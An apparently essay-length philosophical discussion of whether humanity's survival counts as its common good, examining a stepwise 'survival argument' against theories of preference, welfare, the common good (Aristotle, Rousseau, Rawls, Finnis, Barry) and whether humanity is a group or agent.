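# The common good of humanity and the shared preference against extinction

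## The claim that survival is humanity's common good

The common good of a group is whatever serves interests that all its members share, such as a town's supply of drinking water. Political philosophers mostly apply the term to a single political community, and they differ over what it covers. People also speak of the good of humanity as a whole, but human beings disagree, often deeply, about what makes a life or a society good, so it is unclear whether anything is good for all of them together. Avoiding human extinction looks like an exception, because almost everyone seems to want humanity to continue, whatever else they want. Humanity may therefore have at least this one good in common.

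Appeals to the good of humanity are common, and *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) collects several from codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, asks its members to contribute to human well-being, and its code refers to the lives of all people. The Asilomar Principles, guidelines for AI research, would permit superintelligent machines only for the benefit of all humanity. Berendt notes that the wording varies between "all people" and "as many people as possible", and that the codes offer no way to settle conflicts between ideals. The AI publications she examined named the common good as a goal but did not define it.

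One way around the difficulty is to rely on a narrower value. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, defends measuring a possible disaster by the number of human lives that would be lost. A count of lives cannot represent all the values that guide people, but people share the value of human life more widely, and hold it more strongly, than most others. Anyone who wanted to base extinction-risk policy on something else would first have to establish a fairly firm consensus on it.

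Critch and Krueger (2020) similarly focus on the survival of the species in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examines how twenty-nine directions for technical research might each help to avoid human extinction. They chose extinction over global catastrophes in general for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". What would count as extinction is fairly clear, whereas "global catastrophe" invites digressions about where to draw the line, and people broadly agree that the survival of the species matters.

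Critch and Krueger also set aside a more ambitious subject, AI that provably benefits the whole of human society. They thought researchers working on it would have to settle or dissolve the question of what it means to benefit humanity, and individual preferences are "ill-defined, plastic, and not in universal agreement". It might be easier to agree on which scenarios count as extinction, or at least on the general aim of avoiding them all. The two subjects overlap, because on most definitions of benefit that people could broadly accept, a system that benefited everyone would leave humanity able to avoid extinction. This makes survival a condition of benefit, which is a weaker claim than that survival is itself a benefit.

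The same thought shaped their definition of a misaligned AI system, one whose behaviour goes against human values. They counted the very powerful systems that concerned them as misaligned if humanity could not survive their deployment. They wrote that what would count as success for all humanity is open to much debate, but that people largely agree that a world in which humans cannot survive would be a bad outcome. They suspected that nearly everyone would rank many other outcomes below the status quo too.

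They wanted a subject that researchers with different values could discuss, and they expressly declined to argue that survival is an overriding ethical priority. For that practical purpose, it is enough that people agree, but more is needed to show that the agreement gives humanity a common good.

### The survival argument

People who appeal to the shared wish for survival usually leave most of the premises unstated. In full, the survival argument runs as follows.

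1. Humanity is a group that can have a good in common.
2. Almost everyone prefers that humanity not go extinct.
3. They prefer the same thing.
4. What almost all members of a group prefer is good for the group.
5. So survival is part of humanity's common good.

A further claim often travels with it:

6. This is enough to guide what people do together.

Step 2 is a factual claim that surveys can test. Step 3 is needed because people can agree in words but want different things. For example, two neighbours might sign a petition to save the old cinema, one to keep watching films there and the other only to stop a tower block from going up on the site. Step 4 moves from what people want to what is good. It also has to justify passing over the few who disagree, because a common good serves interests that all members share and step 2 covers only "almost everyone".

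Someone can accept the conclusion but reject the argument for it. A religious believer may hold that humanity ought to continue because God wills it, and consider the number of people who want it irrelevant. Someone else may accept everything up to step 5 but not step 6. Critch and Krueger imagine a group willing to accept a certain level of extinction risk for a political agenda it thinks important. Its members may sincerely prefer that humanity survive but disagree with other people about how much risk to its survival is acceptable.

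### Preference, interest and moral judgment

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, whatever the reason for it. An interest is what makes a person's life go better, whether or not the person wants it. A moral judgment is a view about what is right, or about which outcome is morally better. Suppose a town plans to close its high street to cars. A shopkeeper prefers to keep the street open because she thinks her customers drive. But most of them walk and would linger in a quieter street, so the closure is in her interest. She may also believe the town would be right to close the street, since children cross there on the way to school, and still prefer that it stay open.

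According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the notion of preference varies from one discipline to another. Economists often measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) object that getting what they prefer does not always make people better off. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and even when they are, false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them.

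The gap between people's preferences and their interests can be very wide in the case of extinction. A woman of ninety with no children may strongly prefer that humanity outlast her by ten thousand years. It is hard to see how events so far off could make her life go better, and her preference may rest on a moral judgment or on attachment to the species. Step 2 counts her preference anyway, but the conclusion is about a common good, and therefore about interests.

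How much step 4 has to show depends on what an interest is, which philosophers dispute. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) sets out two of the rival accounts. On preference-satisfaction theories, people are well off to the extent that their own preferences are satisfied. On objective-list theories, goods such as health, education and friendship make people well off whatever they happen to prefer. If a preference-satisfaction theory counts every preference, humanity's survival is good for the woman of ninety simply because she wants it. On an objective-list theory, humanity's survival is good for people only if it is on the list or they need it for something on the list.

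### Good for someone and good simply

Rain on a Saturday in June may be good for a farmer and bad for a couple hosting an outdoor party. Whether it is good that it rained, without reference to anyone in particular, is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) illustrates the difference with two sentences, "it is good for him to talk to her" and "it is good that you came". Philosophers call the second kind of goodness "good simpliciter", or good simply.

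Philosophers disagree about how what is "good simply" relates to what is "good for" someone. On one view, what is "good simply" is the sum of what is good for each person. Philippa Foot thought that when people seem to call something good simply, they could be understood to mean that it is good for someone they haven't mentioned. Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard have each claimed that nothing can be good without being good for someone, while G. E. Moore struggled to make sense of "good for" at all. Abma's *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* surveys the debate and treats it as a dispute about final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. The dispute is over whether having final value means benefiting someone or being good simply, or whether there are both kinds.

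A common good is good for a group. This differs from what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as good from everyone's point of view, since a thing might be good from everyone's point of view without benefiting everyone. The phrase "good for humanity" also doesn't show that humanity itself can benefit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people say that an outfit is bad for a tan line, and they say this without supposing that a tan line has a welfare of its own.

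The two kinds of goodness can also conflict. Some people hold that humanity's early extinction would be a gain on balance, because of what humans do to other species. They could accept without contradiction both step 5, that survival would be good for humanity, and the view that humanity's end would be better, simply.

### Grounding and evidence

To ground a claim is to make it true, rather than to be evidence that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) gives the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Their picketing makes it true that they are on strike, though only in part, because they must also work for the company. An earlier quarrel, perhaps over payroll deductions, caused the strike; the picketing did not. Picketing is also not the same thing as striking, since drivers can strike by following every safety rule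 so closely that work slows to a crawl. An empty loading bay is evidence that the drivers are on strike, but it does not make that true, even in part.

Step 4 has two readings. The near-universal preference might be wholly or partly what makes survival good for humanity, or it might be a sign that survival is good for some other reason. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, takes the second view of individual welfare, holding that satisfying people's preferences can serve as evidence of their well-being but does not constitute it.

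Suppose that over a few generations most people stopped caring whether humanity continued. If the shared preference against extinction was all that made survival a common good, survival would no longer be one. If the preference was only evidence that survival is a common good, that evidence would be gone, but whatever made survival good might remain.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the end of the human species. Existential catastrophe is a broader concept, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It includes disasters that leave people alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the examples of a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence and a dictatorship that takes permanent control of the whole world.

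People can agree that extinction would be bad and still disagree about what it would mean for humanity to fulfil its potential. Similarly, no one disputes that a gifted violin student who dies at twenty has lost her future, but people may disagree about whether she wastes her potential if she becomes an accountant instead. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises an influential account by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which it is an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect that many people would find this hard to accept. They grant that most people may agree on avoiding extinction,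 but they expect far more disagreement about which futures are worth protecting.

Greaves points out that, of the definitions in the literature, only those framed in terms of extinction use purely descriptive language; the others build in some view of what is valuable. Greaves thinks even extinction needs qualifying. Humanity will end eventually whatever anyone does, so the worry must be about premature extinction. And if humans slowly evolved into another species, that would be no cause for concern in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the disappearance of the biological species from the loss of humanity's future, because descendants or other successors might carry civilisation on. Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but digital emulations of human minds carried on.

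A descriptive definition helps people agree on whether extinction has happened, but they may still disagree about whether it would be bad. Greaves notes that it is controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, and that the answer depends partly on how to value lives that would never begin. If the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, premature extinction plausibly forfeits an immense amount of welfare, but if an outcome can be worse only by being worse for particular people, it is much less clear what would be lost.

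## What a common good is

Step 5 of the survival argument is that survival is part of humanity's common good. Whether this is true depends on what a common good is, and people use the phrase in at least four senses: the total welfare of a group, a benefit to each of its members, what economists call a public good, or the shared interests that members of a community owe it to one another to look after. A policy can be for the common good in one of these senses and against it in another.

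### Four meanings of the phrase

The total welfare of a group is the sum of how well off its members are. Calculating it requires giving each person a number and assuming that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it. Classical utilitarians judge actions by such a total, everyone's pleasure minus everyone's pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* points out that they define this total without mentioning any relationship between people. On their view, parents should feed their own children only when doing so produces the greatest total.

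Thakkar (2022), in *Working for the Common Good*, objects to defining the common good as total welfare. If the two were the same, nobody would need a separate term. Anyone who used the term would also be taking sides in a moral dispute, because in theory total welfare might be highest if the majority enslaved a small minority.

A policy benefits each member of a group only if it leaves every one of them better off. Thakkar finds that few things pass this test once you count what people pay for them. Anyone may attend a national opera, but a taxpayer who dislikes opera is worse off for funding it. Courts that enforce contracts may help everyone, but they help the rich more than the poor, and the extra help is a private benefit.

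Economists define a public good as a benefit that nobody can keep from anyone else and that one person's use does not diminish. *The Common Good* (Argandoña, 2011) gives the example of national defence. An ice cream is a private good, since its owner can refuse to share it and eating it uses it up. Fish in a lake are a common resource, because anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer for the rest. People can enjoy a public good without paying for it, and economists use this to explain why states tax people to provide them.

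The economists' definition of a public good covers only whether people can be kept from using a thing and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A firework display over a town is a public good even if it matters little to anyone. A public library, strictly speaking, is not one, because the librarian can refuse someone a card and a book on loan is unavailable to other readers.

On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a community's common good consists of certain interests that all its members have and that their relationship obliges them to care for, together with the facilities that serve those interests. A family's home is part of its common good because the members owe it to one another to look after everyone's interest in shelter and safety. The interests are abstract, so very different things can serve them. For example, street lights and a flood wall both serve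 an interest in safety.

The obligation applies to people's motives as well as their conduct. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical society in which high salaries and close supervision fill every public post with people who do the job properly but care only about their private lives. A supreme court judge there might give consistent rulings purely for the pay. Such a society could have plenty of public goods and high total welfare. Philosophers in this tradition still think it has a moral defect, because nobody in it cares about the law or the interests the law protects.

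### Three neighbours and a well

Suppose Asha, Ben and Carol each have a welfare of 4, and their council can afford one of three policies. Policy P gives Asha a monopoly on the local trade, which makes her much better off and the other two slightly worse off. Policy Q provides all three with a well that never runs low and that nobody can fence off. Policy R gives Asha a coat, Ben a bicycle and Carol a piano.

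| Policy | Asha, Ben, Carol | Total | Who gains | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | – | – |
| P | 12, 3, 3 | 18 | Asha | Nothing |
| Q | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | All three | The well |
| R | 5, 6, 9 | 20 | All three | Nothing |

If the common good is total welfare, the gifts (R) are best and the well (Q) is worst, ranking below even the monopoly (P), which harms two of the three people. If the common good is a benefit to each person, the monopoly fails, while the well and the gifts both pass. This second meaning gives no reason to prefer the well to the gifts, since Asha fares the same under both and the other two fare better with the gifts.

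Only Q provides a public good. If the neighbours could drain the well, though, it would be a common resource, like the fish in the lake.

Q is also the only policy that could provide a common good in the sense of shared interests, but for a different reason. The well serves an interest in clean water that all three neighbours share. For it to be their common good in this sense, they must also owe it to one another to look after that interest, as they do if they live in the same village and regard keeping one another in water as part of being neighbours. If they were strangers camping near the well for one night, it would still be a public good, but not their common good in this sense.

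The common good need not be whatever is best overall. The well is the common good even though the gifts would leave two people better off than the well would, and nobody worse off. The neighbours might sensibly choose the gifts. Each would then have something good, but they would have nothing in common to look after.

Nebel (2022), in *The Theoretical Framework*, describes a village where people build a school and pay a teacher. Even villagers who cannot read help with the work. A shopkeeper rents an empty classroom to store his goods and gradually fills the whole building, until the teacher has to hold lessons in the playground. Nebel thinks the villagers would be angry, more because they built the place to be a school than because each has lost a share of something. Asha and Ben would have no such complaint if Carol sold her piano.

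### Which interests people share

People who mean the same thing by "common good" may still disagree about what belongs to it. Thakkar, crediting the political philosopher John Rawls, distinguishes a concept, which people of different moral outlooks can all use, from conceptions of it, which commit them to particular values. A libertarian and a religious conservative might both say that the common good is what serves the shared interests of citizens, but have very different views of what those interests are.

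Aristotle thought that citizens share an interest in living well. For him, this meant engaging in activities worth doing for their own sake, such as philosophy and music, and in the governing and educating that make them possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this life to a play, which has interdependent parts and can only be performed by a group. It suggests a university as a modern analogy, because its members maintain libraries and playing fields for the sake of their shared life.

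Aristotle denied that an alliance for defence and trade was enough to make a political community. Corinth and Megara, he argued, would still be two cities even if their walls touched. He also classed governments by whose interest they served. One person, a few or many could rule rightly if they ruled for the common interest. But he meant the interest common to citizens, and his ideal city would have commonly owned slaves to work the land.

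In *What is a Common Good?*, Nieswandt (2025) gives a definition in the same spirit, but without the list of worthwhile activities. She defines a common good as one that can exist only for a group as a whole, and whose realisation is part of each member's own good. Her simplest example is a couple. Neither partner can have a good marriage alone, and having one is part of what makes each partner's life go well. The neighbours' well may not meet this definition, since Asha could in principle have a well of her own.

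Natural-law theorists, who base morality and law on what is good for human beings by nature, adopted much of this but disagree about what kind of value the common good has. *The Distinctive Common Good* (2016) distinguishes three conceptions. Roughly, on the instrumental conception the common good is a set of conditions that help individuals achieve their own good, on the aggregative conception it is those individual goods taken together, and on the distinctive conception it is a further good that belongs to the community as such. The paper defends the distinctive conception.

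The legal philosopher John Finnis holds that the common good is fundamentally the good of individuals, so benefiting "the community" means benefiting its members. He also uses "common good" for the conditions that let people work together to give each a better chance to flourish. For example, people who live beside a dangerous sea cannot protect themselves individually, but together they can build a dyke. The dyke is a means to their good, and Finnis warns against absorbing people into common enterprises as if these were ends in themselves.

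In *Transcendence of the Political Common Good*, Goyette takes Finnis to hold that the political common good is instrumental, in that families struggle to secure justice and peace without a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead places Finnis beside Aristotle, among those who locate common interests in a shared activity. Both readings have some basis, since Finnis counts friendship within a community as part of each person's good. Argandoña objects that an instrumental account omits the good of the community itself. He is criticising the definition in Catholic social teaching, which describes the common good as the social conditions that help people to reach fulfilment.

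In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argues that people needed societies because their interests clashed, and could form them because those interests had something in common. The general will is a people's will for this common interest. It differs from the will of all, which is only the sum of what people want for themselves. In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, he writes that the general will is what remains of those private wills after their opposing parts cancel out. Suppose each household in a village wants the council to mend its own lane first, but they all want a flood wall. The demands about the lanes cancel out, which leaves the shared demand for the wall.

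Rousseau thought that the common interest uniting people does more to make their will general than the number of people who want the same thing. If nine households in ten voted to make the tenth pay for the wall, they would be pursuing a private interest that they happened to share. He also thought that a people always wills its own good but does not always see what it is. For both reasons, a large majority in favour of something does not show that it is in the common interest.

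Brian Barry, a political philosopher whose account Thakkar sets out, found common interests by considering people in particular roles. A woman has one set of interests as a motorist and another as a pedestrian, and her net interest in a policy is what remains after weighing all her roles. Very few policies are in everyone's net interest. Poor relief, for example, will almost always cost the rich more than they can expect to get back. But both rich and poor are members of the public, and someone who thinks about poor relief purely in that role, without regard to which member she is, may well find it in her interest. Barry defined the public interest as "those interests which people have in common qua members of the public".

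In *The Common Good*, a chapter written in Barry's honour, Philip Pettit applies this to the common good, which he thinks cannot plausibly mean people's common net interests. Barry himself distinguished the common good from the "public interest", which he thought was chiefly a term for administrators. He thought people usually speak of the common good when they ask someone to act against his own net interest, as when walkers ask a landowner to let a coastal path cross his fields. Thakkar adds that acting for the common good sometimes benefits the person who does it. For example, a drug company executive who agrees to sell a vaccine at cost may help to stop a disease that would have reached his own family.

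Rawls also based the common good on a role, that of the equal citizen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people in that role share an interest in having a full set of basic liberties and a fair chance of reaching the more attractive positions in society. His common good consists of the social conditions that serve these interests, including courts, schools and freedom of conscience. Unlike Aristotle's citizens, who share a way of life, Rawls's need to share only the conditions that allow each of them to choose one. For example, someone who joins a monastery and someone who leaves it both depend on freedom of conscience.

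### Communal and distributive conceptions

On communal conceptions of the common good, citizens sometimes have to set aside their private interests and consider only the interests they have as citizens. In a debate about trade rules, for example, they would consider what is good for the national economy and ignore the effects on their own industries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this view with the case of a family whose house catches fire. The family should try to save the house, and it would be wrong for one of them to direct the hose at his own bedroom or to insist that everyone's room get an equal share of the water.

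On a distributive conception, citizens look for a fair way to respond to those competing interests rather than setting them aside. Many philosophers use Rawls's difference principle, which calls for equal prospects except where inequalities make the prospects of the worst-off group as good as possible. In the neighbours' case, the worst-off person has 3 under P and 5 under both Q and R. The inequality in R therefore doesn't benefit the worst off, so the principle favours the well. A different version, which compares the next worst off when the worst off are tied, would favour the gifts.

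Rawls's conception of the common good was mainly communal, even though he proposed the difference principle. He wanted citizens to settle as many questions as possible by looking only at the interests they share as equals, and he thought they could settle questions of public health and national defence this way. He reserved the difference principle for questions that citizens could not settle by common interests alone.

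The encyclopedia suggests that he may have valued the solidarity this involves. When citizens act for an interest they all share, each works for the others in the same way the others work for her, whereas under the difference principle everyone works especially for the worst off. But a communal approach can hide a conflict. A family that agrees to save the house may still have to decide who goes back inside, and someone who is always sent in first may think the appeal to common interests is convenient for the others.

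### Substantive and procedural conceptions

On a substantive conception, a thing belongs to the common good because of what it does for people. The well would serve the neighbours' interest in clean water even if they had never discussed it. On a procedural conception, the common good is whatever a group's members choose when they form a shared will in the right way. If the neighbours held a fair discussion and chose a bandstand, the bandstand would be their common good.

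People who hold substantive views often care a great deal about procedure, so the two kinds of view are easy to confuse. Some theorists of democracy, for example, think that laws ought to serve common interests and that voting is the most reliable way to find out which laws do. They treat a vote as evidence of the common good, whereas on a purely procedural view something is part of the common good because people voted for it. Interpreters of Rousseau disagree about which view he held, since he tied legitimate law to the people's vote but also held that the people could be wrong.

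Pettit's position lies between the two. As Thakkar explains it, the public interest is what citizens would judge it to be if they were well placed to reason together. Actual citizens can therefore get it wrong; otherwise they would have nothing to debate. A group that reasons together for long enough builds up considerations that its members accept as relevant, and the policy those considerations best support is in the common interest. For instance, a village that has argued for decades about its well may come to accept that any plan that leaves someone without water in August needs a strong justification.

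Procedural views appeal to people who doubt that a modern society can agree on a substantive list of goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some procedural theorists treat the common good as an ideal that people keep debating and revising, and see the debate as a way for people to learn what they have in common.

### Whether the survival of a species could count

If the common good is total welfare, survival is part of it only when the future is likely to contain more good than bad. People's preferences would matter only through their effect on the total, so step 2 would add very little to the survival argument.

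If a common good has to benefit each person, whether preventing extinction is a common good depends on how humanity would end. A disaster that killed everybody would harm almost everyone alive, so almost everyone would benefit from preventing it, but they would benefit by keeping their own lives. Humanity could also end without anyone being killed, if people stopped having children. The last generation would then grow old with no one younger to look after them, but an old person who died early in the decline might lose nothing.

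Humanity's survival fits the economists' definition of a public good fairly well, provided it is a benefit at all. No one could restrict a world where humanity continues to only some people, and one person living in it leaves no less of it for others. But the survival argument still has to show that humanity's continuing benefits the people who live in that world, because the definition does not settle this.

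Conceptions built on shared interests treat survival in different ways. For Aristotle, it could be at most a small part of the common good. He thought that people come together partly for the sake of mere life, and that there might be something noble even in that, but that a city exists for the sake of living well. On this view, a species needs to survive to have a common good, but survival alone isn't enough. Rawls's conception gives a similar result. Liberties and opportunities require living citizens, but humanity could survive for thousands of years under a tyranny that denied people both, or die out peacefully with everyone's liberties intact to the end.

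Finnis's account can more easily include survival, because protection from extinction resembles the dyke in that people cannot provide it alone and each of them needs it to flourish. Searl extends the natural-law approach in *A Normative Theory of International Law Based on New Natural Law Theory* by positing an "international common good", made up of conditions that serve human welfare and that countries can bring about only by cooperating. Protection against a pandemic that could kill everyone seems to qualify. But if the common good is the good of individual members, as Finnis thinks, it is unclear how far it includes people who will be born only if humanity continues.

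Of all these writers, Rousseau comes closest to making survival the common good. In *That the General Will Is Indestructible*, he writes that people who regard themselves as a single body have one will, directed at "their common preservation and general well-being". But he was writing about a people assembled under its own laws, and he held that the social contract aims to preserve the parties to it. Future generations are not parties to any such contract. He would also have denied that wide agreement is enough to establish a common good, since the agreement in step 2 might be only a will of all, in which each person wants humanity to survive for private reasons.

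Barry's approach may be more useful to a defender of the survival argument, who has to account for the few people who do not want humanity to survive. If being human is a role, as being a member of the public is, then people might have an interest in humanity's survival simply as human beings, whatever their net interests are. Both the childless woman of ninety and someone who would be glad to see humanity end could have that interest. But it may count for very little in a person's life as a whole. A man who sold his car years ago has no interest as a motorist in better roads. People cannot give up being human as he gave up driving, but some may doubt that being human gives them any interest in the thirtieth century.

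Humanity's survival clearly meets one condition of Nieswandt's definition, because it cannot exist for one person separately. It is much less obvious whether survival is also part of each person's own good. That depends on which theory of welfare is correct, a dispute that also affects step 4.

On a communal conception, survival looks like the burning house, since nobody can have a larger share of it than anyone else. But countries would still have to decide who pays for the precautions and who gives up profitable but dangerous activities, and a distributive conception is better suited to those decisions. On a procedural conception, survival would be part of the common good if humanity chose it through the right kind of deliberation. Humanity has never held such a deliberation, and millions of people separately giving the same answer to a survey would not amount to one.

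On Thakkar's own account, only a purposive association can have a common good. Such an association is a group held together by a joint activity, such as a book club or a state. Three strangers on a beach who rescue a drowning child act together for an excellent reason, but he denies that they act for a common good, because they were not a group before the rescue and will not be one afterwards. A hit squad does have a common good, on his account, though a bad one. He thinks humanity is only potentially a purposive association, so it has a common good only potentially. Thakkar accepts that this conflicts with the way many people talk, and suggests that by "the common good of humanity" they most likely mean total welfare.

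## Whether humanity is a group that can have a common good

Step 1 of the survival argument is that humanity is a group that can have a common good. This step is in doubt if a common good exists only among people whose relationship obliges them to look after certain shared interests. Most of the eight billion people now alive will never meet, and it isn't obvious that they have any relationship.

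The relationship would also have to be fairly demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most conceptions of the common good involve solidarity, which means giving some of another person's interests the kind of weight one gives one's own. For example, a person must offer the couch to a friend who has nowhere to sleep. Fellow citizens owe each other something similar but less intimate. A fisherman in Peru and a dentist in Norway do not seem to owe each other anything of the kind. They have a duty not to rob or kill each other, but they owe that to everyone, and a common good depends on duties that come from a particular relationship.

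A defender of step 1 can either deny that a common good requires such a tie or argue that human beings already have that tie. The better answer depends on what "humanity" means.

### Four meanings of "humanity"

"Humanity" can refer to the human species, to everyone now alive, or to all past, present and future generations. It can also refer to a collective agent, meaning a group that has its own aims and acts on them.

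A species can do well while its members do badly. Domestic chickens outnumber every other kind of bird, but most of them live short lives in crowded sheds, and the success of their species doesn't benefit them. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain made a similar point about bees in *The Person and the Common Good* (1947). He grants that a hive can function well but denies that this is a common good, because a common good has to benefit the persons who make up the group. On this view, step 5 holds only if the persistence of *Homo sapiens* benefits human beings.

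Everyone now alive is the easiest group to define and the only one that surveys can reach, so step 2 is most naturally about them. But if humanity lasts for thousands of years, most of the people who benefit will belong to later generations. "All generations" fits the subject of extinction better, though nearly all its members are dead or not yet born. "Humanity" can also mean a collective agent, which people seem to have in mind when they say that humanity landed on the Moon in 1969, although one government carried out the landing.

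### Whether humanity is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential theory of when a group counts as an agent. They define an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and can act to change its surroundings when the two don't match. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies this definition to AI systems. A simple robot can meet it, and so can a corporation, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes as the standard example of a collective agent in law. A chain of bakeries, for instance, has accounts that record the rising price of flour, a board that sets a profit target, and managers who change the recipes when profits fall short.

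Humanity has nothing comparable. Individual people have beliefs and aims, but no body's findings count as what humanity believes, no procedure settles what humanity wants, and nobody can commit everyone to a plan. Taking the majority view would not solve this problem, for a reason List and Pettit have done much to explain. Suppose three countries are deciding whether to launch a mission against a comet, and each thinks they should launch only if the comet is dangerous and the mission would work.

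| | Is the comet dangerous? | Would the mission work? | Should they launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Country B | Yes | No | No |
| Country C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three countries is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for launching and a majority rejects the launch. To act as one agent, the three would need a rule for cases like this, such as voting only on the reasons and doing what follows from them. A survey in which nearly everyone prefers survival doesn't apply such a rule, so it doesn't show that humanity as an agent prefers anything.

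Humanity could come closer to being an agent than it is now. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) contrasts a well-organised team with individuals who each pursue their own course. Humanity is between the two. Under the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has joined, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, set up panels of scientists to report on its condition, and tightened the limits on harmful chemicals in response to the panels' reports. On that subject, they did roughly what List and Pettit require of a group agent, though the agent was arguably a league of governments rather than humanity.

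However, step 1 may not need humanity to be an agent. A hundred passengers on a ferry that is taking on water, with no crew and no shared language, would have no joint beliefs or plans, but they would all have an interest in the ferry staying afloat. They would have this interest before anyone thought of organising the bailing, and it would be their reason for organising it. Agency doesn't guarantee a common good either, since a company can pursue its targets efficiently while making everyone who works there miserable.

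Thakkar would probably object that the passengers, like his three strangers who rescue a drowning child, are not a group held together by a joint activity. But the strangers act for someone else's good, whereas keeping the ferry afloat is good for every passenger. His example shows at most that acting together isn't enough to give people a common good. If he also denies that the passengers have a common good, a defender of the survival argument can reply that they have something very similar.

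The ferry example makes it plausible that a group can share an interest without being an agent. The relational view also requires that the group's members owe it to one another to look after that interest, and whether they do is harder to settle. A passenger who finds the hole and has something to plug it with surely can't just ignore it. Other writers have tried to show that human beings in general have obligations of this kind.

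### What might connect eight billion strangers

The Catholic Church has long taught that there is a universal common good. In *Pacem in Terris*, his encyclical on world peace (Vatican, 1963), Pope John XXIII describes it as the good "of the whole human family". He gives two grounds for it. The first is that all human beings are equal in natural dignity and so form a family that no era can break up. The second is that each country's prosperity and security now depend on those of the rest, so no state can properly pursue its own interests in isolation.

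Equal dignity makes people alike in an important respect, but it doesn't by itself create a relationship between them. If people of equal dignity lived on a planet that no one here could ever reach, it would be odd to say that they and we had a common good. John XXIII considered the human family more than a comparison because he believed that all people share an origin and a destiny in God, but someone who doesn't believe this can't reach his conclusion on the same grounds. Interdependence is a real connection that anyone can recognise, but it can also connect enemies, as when two hostile countries draw on the same river.

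Pope Leo XIV (2026) observes in *Magnifica Humanitas* that trade and digital networks already tie people's lives together across the world, but he holds that this amounts to solidarity in the fullest sense only when it becomes a conscious choice. He also thinks that pursuing a common good turns a collection of individuals into a people. If so, humanity might become the right kind of group by looking after its survival, without having to be one first. Maritain similarly thought that the common good of nations tended towards a common good of the whole civilised world but had not yet become one.

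Leo XIV's account creates a separate problem for the survival argument. He denies that the common good is either the sum of individual benefits or the "intersection" of people's particular interests. A preference that nearly everyone happens to have is such an intersection. Someone who accepts the Catholic case for step 1 therefore can't infer step 5 directly from step 2.

The southern African idea of ubuntu suggests a closer tie between people. Sedmak (2022), in *The Systemic Outcome of Common Good Dynamics*, presents it as the thought that "we are human together or we are not human at all", so the well-being of a community and that of each member depend on each other. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses committed under apartheid, adopted ubuntu as a guiding principle to restore the dignity of all South Africans. If people become fully human only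 through others, nobody is entirely a stranger. Sedmak concludes that a common good must leave no one out, even when excluding a few people would do the most good in total.

But people become human mainly through their parents, teachers and neighbours. A child in Durban needs some other people, but not all of humanity, to learn to speak. Sedmak himself treats humanity as the intended end point of work for the common good, which suggests that people still have to build a community of all human beings.

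The American writer Jonathan Schell thought that humanity is already a community. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), his book about nuclear war, he took from the philosopher Hannah Arendt the idea of a "common world" of institutions, cities, languages, arts and sciences that people enter at birth and leave at death. Each generation inherits this world, alters it a little and passes it on. Descartes had tried to prove his own existence from the fact that he was thinking, and Schell cites Lewis Mumford's reply that Descartes could not have uttered "I think" without the help of countless other people, going back thousands of years.

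Schell distinguished between two losses that a nuclear war might cause, mass death and human extinction. If most people died but a few million survived on a habitable planet, billions of lives would end early, but the species might recover. If a chemical sterilised everyone and did no other harm, nobody would die earlier, but the human world would still end. Schell concluded that extinction threatens above all what people hold in common, because "birth is our common possession", while each death belongs only to the person who dies.

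This is probably the best positive case for step 1, because it identifies something people share that depends on the species surviving. But the connection is looser than that of a family or a village. A woman in Lima who uses algebra has inherited it from mathematicians in Baghdad, but it doesn't follow that she owes anything in particular to people living in Baghdad now. She may have a duty to pass on what she received, and she could do this by teaching her own children.

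Schell also denied that the common good could measure the worth of humanity as a whole. People use the common good to weigh one thing in human life against another, and it presupposes a community whose aims it can reconcile. For the same reason, he thought no one could say without qualification that the end of the world would be bad. His point counts much more against the claim that humanity's survival is good without qualification than against the claim that it is good for people who already exist. Similarly, what is good for an orchestra can't settle whether the world needed one, but the players may still have an interest in the orchestra continuing after they retire.

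A shared danger may also connect people when any of them could cause or prevent it. Passengers on one ferry are connected in this way, because any of them could sink it and any of them might save it, while two sailors in leaking boats on different oceans merely have the same problem. Schell argued that because scientific knowledge spreads everywhere and nuclear weapons could ruin the environment for everyone, in the last analysis "it is all of mankind that threatens all of mankind". The same is true of an engineered virus that could escape from a laboratory in any country. People who can destroy one another by carelessness plausibly owe one another more than strangers usually do, including a share in the precautions.

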